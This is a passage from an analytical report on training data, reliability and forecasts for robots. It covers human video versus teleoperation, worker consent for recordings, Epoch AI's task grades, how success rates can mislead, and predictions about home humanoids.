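Multiplying the two factors of ten makes sense only if each source makes the other more valuable, and nobody has shown that. The author calls the fleet a billion-dollar project, warns that variety would be very hard to get, and expects the biggest problem to be pooling the data and using it well. Still, 3.3 years is not long, and the calculation shows how much Goldberg's timescale depends on the number of robots.

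Its weakest assumption may be that each frame contains only one useful token. A model usually turns each image into hundreds of tokens, and the result depends heavily on how many of them are useful. Someone reading at 300 words a minute takes in about 23,000 tokens an hour. Video at ten frames a second provides 36,000 useful tokens an hour if each frame has one, and 3.6 million if each has 100. At 100 per frame, an hour of video would be worth about 150 hours of reading, and a million hours of video would narrow the gap to a factor of six.

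Measured in bytes, the gap between video and text has already closed. At six bytes per word, Goldberg's 16 trillion words come to about 95 terabytes. Egocentric-100K is 24.8 terabytes, so a million hours in the same format would be about 247 terabytes. But most of those bytes record details such as the grain of a workbench, and consecutive frames are usually almost identical, whereas a writer has already left out most of what doesn't matter. The useful content of an hour of video must lie somewhere between these extremes, and it is lower for skills that depend on force.

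People also learn from far less data. Someone aged 20 who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and HumanNet holds more than eight times that. So a shortage of hours can't be the only reason robots are clumsier than people. Part of the difference is in the data, because a person chooses what to look at, feels what they touch and sees what happens when they try something. But the comparison with people is little reason to expect current methods to need less data. A 20-year-old who read through every waking hour could have covered only about 2 billion words, less than one seven-thousandth of Goldberg's total. Since language models needed vastly more text than people do, robot models may also need vastly more practice.

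When collecting training data, variety matters more than volume. Research cited in *Open-AoE* (2026) found that a robot's ability to cope with new settings follows a power law in the number of environments and objects it trained on, while more demonstrations in the same conditions soon add little. Suppose, for illustration, that the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, and that 50 demonstrations are enough in each. A team with 3,200 demonstrations could record 200 in each of 16 kitchens or 50 in each of 64. If the robot failed 20% of the time in new kitchens under the first plan, it would fail 10% of the time under the second.

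This is why 200,000 hours of package sorting can be less useful to a general robot than a much smaller collection from many homes. It also favours human video. When Ma and colleagues compared samples of about two hours from each source, the human video contained more kinds of places and more combinations of actions and objects. The robots' movements stayed mostly within reach of a fixed workstation.

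Generalist also says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the comparison it published is weak evidence for this. The best and worst of its eight pretraining mixtures differed by less than 5% in prediction error, and the comparison didn't test diversity against volume. The two are also hard to separate, because collecting data in more places usually produces more hours of it.

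### What an hour costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay for an hour of data, so the costs are easier to rank than to measure. Teleoperation is the most expensive, because it ties up a robot and a trained operator for the whole session. If a $20,000 ALOHA station ran for 2,000 hours a year and lasted three years, the equipment would cost

$20,000 / 6,000 ≈ $3.30 per hour,

before repairs. In a rich country the operator's wages would cost several times that, so cheaper robots alone would not make teleoperation cheap. An expensive humanoid, or a station that stands idle most of the day, would change the balance.

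Collecting data with wearable devices doesn't require a robot, but it still takes hardware and someone's time. Generalist describes its devices as low-cost, though it has had to ship thousands of them around the world. A head-worn camera or a phone is simpler, and people can wear one while doing jobs they are already paid to do. Video on the web already exists, so developers pay nothing to record it.

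Cheaper recordings tend to need more work afterwards. Ma and colleagues regard filtering and labelling as a one-time computing cost that software can handle. Skild AI's ratio of three dollars spent on checking data for every dollar spent on collecting it suggests that the cost can still be large.

### The people behind the cameras

Companies collect video from people in several ways. For Egocentric-100K, 14,228 factory workers wore Build AI's camera glasses on assembly lines and in other production jobs, recording an average of about seven hours each. Labellerr says the workers are in Southeast Asia. Reka pays people to film their own household routines and has released 10,865 hours of the footage. JD recruited operators to record work in homes, shops and pharmacies. Ant Group's *Open-AoE* gathered about 2,000 hours from more than 500 people using their own phones.

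The phone system starts recording when the wearer's hands appear and stops when they leave the picture. It gives a spoken prompt to adjust if a hand drifts towards the edge, and it checks for unsteady cameras and movements that break the collection rules. This keeps useless and unintended footage out of the dataset, but it also means that software supervises the wearer's work.

Pay and consent are much less well documented than the cameras. Build AI's dataset page lists the resolution, lens settings and licence, but not what the workers earned, how they agreed to take part or whether anyone blurred their colleagues' faces. Consent is a particular concern in a factory because workers may find it hard to refuse a camera that their employer wants them to wear. They also have reason to care what the video is for, since it could help train a machine to do their job.

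Workers would find it difficult to withdraw consent. Egocentric-100K's licence allows commercial use, and its page showed more than 245,000 downloads in a month. Build AI could delete a worker's folder from its own copy, but not from the copies other people have downloaded. The folders have numbers instead of names, but each holds one worker's recordings, so anyone who recognised a worker in one clip could find the rest of that person's recordings.

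*Open-AoE* describes stronger protections. Its software pixelates faces and other sensitive content and replaces contributors' names and contact details with codes. Ant Group keeps the list that links codes to people, so it can identify contributors when authorised. This could help someone who wants their recordings removed, but it also makes contributors' privacy depend on who has access to the list.

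Deng and Zhou include a privacy review in their process, but someone who posted a cooking video online years ago probably didn't expect it to be used to train robots. Pixelating faces would hide people's identities without getting their consent. Home recordings can also capture people who never signed up, such as children, visitors and patients receiving care, and the person wearing the camera can't consent for all of them.

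## How reliable are robots now, and which routes are advancing fastest?

Robots can already do simple paid work reliably in surroundings that change little. In homes, they still fail too often to work unsupervised. Companies run most of the published tests on their own robots, so how they count successes matters almost as much as the score.

### Epoch AI's five grades

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded the best available robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI. They considered robots of any shape, as long as nobody was controlling them, and looked at reliability, speed, cost and how well each robot coped with new objects and places. These were the grades in February 2026:

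| Grade | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
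| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area | Transporting a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

The robots in commercial use had jobs that left room for error. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but reaching for a glass takes more precision. Warehouse picking also takes more precision, but a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles goods at close to human speed in an area without people, and requests help with items it can't manage. Interviews with roboticists suggested that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

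In the best furniture assembly demonstration, a robot positioned one kind of plank while a person drove all the screws. Rivière and Denain gave cooking a low grade partly because their definition was demanding. It requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Various robots had loaded dishwashers, wiped kitchen counters and put things away, but none had cleaned up completely after a meal.

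### What has changed since February

The clearest progress has been in unfamiliar homes. In September, the humanoid company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes unusually strict rules, which Figure set before the test. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners met within an inch, or make a bed, each within a time limit. An attempt failed if the robot missed a single toy or if a human intervened for safety.

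The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Without pretraining on human video, the same policy succeeded in 8% or 9% of attempts, depending on the account. This is much better evidence of transfer than Epoch had for bedroom tidying in February, but it comes from a company test, not from work for customers. The test also covered towels, while Epoch's laundry task includes trousers and sweaters. By Epoch's definitions, both tasks probably still count as "validated in lab".

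Package sorting has become much faster. Rivière and Denain described a one-hour demonstration in which Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker. In May, Figure's robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in 24 hours, or about one every three seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures. He presumably meant that the work never stopped, since outside experts interviewed by Business Insider saw pauses and occasional errors, according to a digest of its report (2026). The robots worked at Figure's own headquarters, so this task hasn't clearly moved up a grade either.

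Inserting small objects has the strongest case for a higher grade from Epoch. Epoch based its grade on robots that were slow, had low or unclear reliability and showed no transfer to new objects. Since then, DYNA-2 has turned a lockbox key in 90% of attempts, and Physical Intelligence's robots, after practising an insertion, have sometimes done it faster than expert teleoperators. But Epoch's definition requires a robot to handle kinds of lock or plug it hasn't practised with, and there is still little evidence that any can.

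For some other tasks, newer experiments have covered part of what Epoch asked for. GR00T 2 plugged cables into a network switch, which is easier to reach than the inside of a PC. Robots have assembled a stool, but only one they had practised on. π0.7 cooked a sweet potato with coaching, which falls far short of making pasta and then learning a new sauce.

### Robots at work

Some of the best commercial evidence comes from laundry. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check, which means up to about 2,000 were rejected. In a separate 24-hour run, a robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with 99.4% success and no human help. These results may not carry over to household laundry, because a family's clothes vary far more than towels and napkins.

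Picking can also be slow when the items vary. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to put each box into a chute. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The robot needed about five minutes of training for each new product.

Humanoids in factories mostly load and sort parts. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The robot did the same operation throughout, behind extra safety barriers. A Czech article, *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, notes that these numbers show endurance but not how the robot compares with a person.

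About 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts at a Chinese bearing factory. After a year, they had handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Each part took 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. The robots were also far from working full time. The article gives a total running time of about 1,000 hours, which is about 67 hours per robot, or less than two working weeks, if it covers all 15. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only about four parts an hour.

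Humanoid robots completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts at Xiaomi's electric-car factory. Their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). The battery maker CATL claims that humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, which would be impressive because the attached cables twist and sag.

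Most humanoids aren't doing this kind of work. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and data collectors. Driverless cars are much further along. Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities, and they crash less than human drivers in the same areas.

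### The sceptics and the companies

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two experienced humanoid engineers whether their robots could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, considers the vision-language-action approach "doomed to fail". Russ Tedrake of MIT is more hopeful, because today's robots can do a great deal when a person controls them remotely. If he is right, they mainly lack the skill to control their bodies, and better hardware matters less.

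In October, MIT Technology Review argued more broadly that advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data, and that demonstrations often hide remote control or scripting (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Hurst said it was fundamentally flawed to think that more training data will solve this. Given Figure's results, the criticism about failure outside the training data now seems too strong for new rooms and objects, but it is fairer for new tasks.

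Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense told reporters that most humanoids people see are either controlled remotely or limited to very specific chores, according to NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*. The home-robot company 1X says its $20,000 NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder jobs.

Other companies answer that the robots are learning to generalise. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that handling new backgrounds is basically a solved problem for his company. But he gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox in a zipped backpack and is then given one with buckles. It is unclear whether current robots could cope with that change. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

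Physical Intelligence accepts that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need a whole company working on them. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes customers collecting demonstrations, training a model and using its failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one company's robot could smooth the edges of spacers that go into robots of the same type. The announcement includes a wheel loader filling dump trucks on a commercial site, but gives no success rates. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no revenue in October, while Skild AI said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

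Robots that work in a short test can also overheat in longer use or break down over months. Unitree's G1 humanoid works for only five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool. Some of Agility's robots began to fall when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent and disconnected a cable. These faults need hardware fixes rather than a better control policy.

Falling robot prices will reduce the total cost of deployment by a smaller percentage. A McKinsey partner quoted by TechSpot estimates that the robot accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deployment. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, but a fall of that size would reduce the total cost by only about 14%. Lighter humanoids may save more by needing fewer safety systems.

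### What a success rate can hide

Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of at least nine successes is

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. A robot with a true rate of 55.5% fails almost half the time, but it would still succeed at least 9 times in about one 10-trial test out of 40. A robot with a true rate of 99.7% would fail at least once in about the same share of tests. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between about 82% and 95%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 99% reliable, a company would need roughly 300 successes in a row.

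If Figure's 420 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either side of 56%. But there were 14 attempts per home on average, and a slippery floor or awkward bed could spoil several attempts in the same home. If all the attempts in each home succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 30 trials, and the margin would be about 18 points. The true margin is between these two figures.

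Choosing which tasks to report after testing makes a robot look more reliable than it is. Imagine a robot that is 70% reliable at each of 20 tasks, and a company that tries each task ten times. By luck alone, the robot will probably score at least nine out of ten on about three of them. If the company publishes only those three, the robot will appear to be 90% reliable. Videos allow even more selection. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, or an arrangement of objects that avoids everything difficult for the robot.

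Partial credit can also hide failures, as with Skild AI's step-by-step scores. A robot that puts each toy in the basket 96% of the time will clear all 15 toys in about 54% of attempts, so one company could accurately report 96% and another 54% for the same performance.

Companies also mean different things by "new", so readers can't rank these models by comparing the percentages. For Figure, the homes and objects were new, but the robots had already learned each chore elsewhere. For Skild AI, the task was new, but the robot watched a video of it first. NVIDIA counted a task as new if GR00T 2 had no robot demonstrations of it.

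Even a true 99% may not be enough. A robot that does 500 tasks a day will make about five mistakes a day, and its chance of a perfect day is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%,

or about one day in 150. If a person needs five minutes to put each mistake right, the robot takes up 25 minutes of that person's day. One worker could look after about 19 such robots during an eight-hour shift, as long as they didn't fail at the same time. At 90% reliability, each robot would make 50 mistakes and take more than four hours, so one worker couldn't keep up with two. The cost of a mistake matters too, since dropping a towel is much less serious than dropping a pan of hot oil.

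### Shared tests

Independent tests would make these claims easier to compare, but they are expensive because someone has to provide robots and reset the scene. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes one solution, RoboArena, in which people compare pairs of policies. The results give each policy an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a policy rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. But Elo ratings only rank policies against each other, so the best one could still fail most of the time.

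RoboArena has already had problems with gaming. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often didn't complete all their assigned comparisons. If evaluators can choose which results to submit, they can influence the ranking.

Stanford's AI Index reports much worse results than the companies do. Ticong (2026) reported in April, in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, that robots still failed about 88% of household tasks. Figure's later 56% doesn't contradict this because it covers three chores that the company had trained its robots to do. A fair comparison would require both groups of robots to attempt the same chores.

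Other tests compare methods. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and found that a pretrained model given further training on a task matched or beat models trained only on that task in nearly all cases. Anthropic tested general-purpose AI models as supervisors of robot policies. Even the best supervisors made the policy slightly worse at tasks it could do alone, but the strongest helped with tasks it couldn't.

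AgiBot has proposed measuring useful work instead of individual attempts. The company's measure, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, multiplies the number of robots by their autonomous hours and their efficiency relative to a benchmark. If the benchmark is a person who loads a part in 15 seconds, a robot that takes 37.5 seconds has an efficiency of 0.4. Ten such robots working for eight hours would provide 32 hours of effective work. The measure makes slow robots easier to compare with people but leaves out their cost.

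### Comparing the routes

No shared test follows the main training routes over time, so the table compares what each could do on the tasks its developers chose:

| Route | By 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | π0 folded laundry after training on over 10,000 hours of robot data | π0.6 averaged 52% on the Robot Olympics chores | GEN-1 reached 99% on chosen packing and folding tasks with about an hour of robot data each | Operators' time, and mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover |
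| Human video | Models learned Minecraft, and Ego4D offered 3,670 hours of daily activities | Figure's robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms | Helix 2.5 completed 56% of three types of chore in unfamiliar homes | No record of force, and a continuing need for some robot data |
| Simulation | Four-legged robots could climb stairs | Humanoids could learn to walk after 15 minutes of training | A robot trained in simulation opened lightly closed jars in 53 of 60 attempts | Inaccurate contact, soft objects and surprises |
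| Practice on real machines | Package-sorting machines recorded their own work | π∗0.6 roughly doubled the number of successes per hour on several chores | A day of practice by 96 robots raised phone packing from 79% to 98% | Resetting the scene, judging attempts and wear |

Of the training routes, human video advanced most during 2026 in helping robots cope with unfamiliar places. Figure's *Project Go-Big* used human video alone to teach robots to navigate cluttered rooms. A year later, human video helped them handle unfamiliar toys and bedding, though they also needed data for each chore. The amount of video is also growing quickly. Леви reports that Figure collects about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, collecting a million hours takes 20 days, and matching Goldberg's 877 million hours would take about 48 years.

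Practice is the fastest way to make a robot reliable at one job. In the phone-packing experiment, it cut the failure rate twelvefold in a day, from 20.8% to 1.7%. Pretraining on human video cut Figure's failure rate only by about half, but in homes the robots had never seen. Which route has progressed more therefore depends on whether the robot is needed for one job, as in a factory, or for work in unfamiliar homes.

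Demonstrations have improved more steadily, and they remain part of most successful systems. Published robot datasets have grown slowly, but Maxam reports that Xiaomi pretrained its model on 100,000 hours of "real-world robot data", about ten times as much as π0 used. Companies define that phrase differently, so the true increase may be smaller. At Xiaomi's factory, the failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach 0.1% in about seven and a half more months, but the last failures are often the rarest and hardest to fix.

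Simulation has produced the most spectacular movements, but these can make robots look more reliable than they are. NVIDIA's Jim Fan compares robots trained this way to a blind gymnast, who can perform a practised routine perfectly but fails when an unexpected kerb gets in the way. Better motors may also partly explain why robots now sprint faster. Robots have improved more slowly at handling objects.

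General-purpose models show the fastest measured improvement, in Leet and colleagues' tests, but they started from a low level. The routes also increasingly overlap. For example, GEN-1 used recordings from wearable devices, robot data and practice, so its success can't be credited to any one of them alone.

### Forecasts

The target dates for several forecasts about driverless cars, a type of robot, have already passed. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years. None of this happened on time, and people still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

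Benjie Holson made the opposite mistake, and robots completed most of his Robot Olympics sooner than he had expected. He told Scientific American that he had thought robots would need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. His error may have differed from the car companies' because he was predicting demonstrations, while they were predicting products that would work almost everywhere. A few examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the same technology can work in a laboratory sooner than expected and still take longer than expected to reach the market.

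According to Futurism's *Robots Have a Small Problem*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that robotics' "ChatGPT moment" was just around the corner, and a year later that it had arrived. Those statements are too vague to check, but he also claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year. With less than a month of 2026 left, they are still far from that level across everyday physical work.

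Several forecasts can be checked soon. 1X says US deliveries of NEO will start in 2026. Renault plans to have ten humanoids working by the end of 2026 and 350 one year later. Elon Musk says Tesla could sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years.

Some optimists and sceptics have similar timelines for home robots. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* argues in November 2026 that workable humanoids aren't far off. Reports of the article agree that it predicts large numbers in American homes within five to 15 years (2031 to 2041). Digi24's *Vor avea un impact economic uluitor* puts the number at hundreds of thousands, while Minval Politika's *The Economist* refers to the first million. Hurst expects useful home robots in about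 ten years, the middle of that range.

Others doubt that home humanoids will come even then. Marc Theermann, Boston Dynamics' chief strategy officer, isn't sure they will arrive in the foreseeable future, according to Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025). Rodney Brooks predicted in Fortune (2025) that today's humanoids would be "long gone and mostly conveniently forgotten". He also argues that people underestimate the work of building supply chains and supporting customers, which even a robot that handled objects flawlessly would require.
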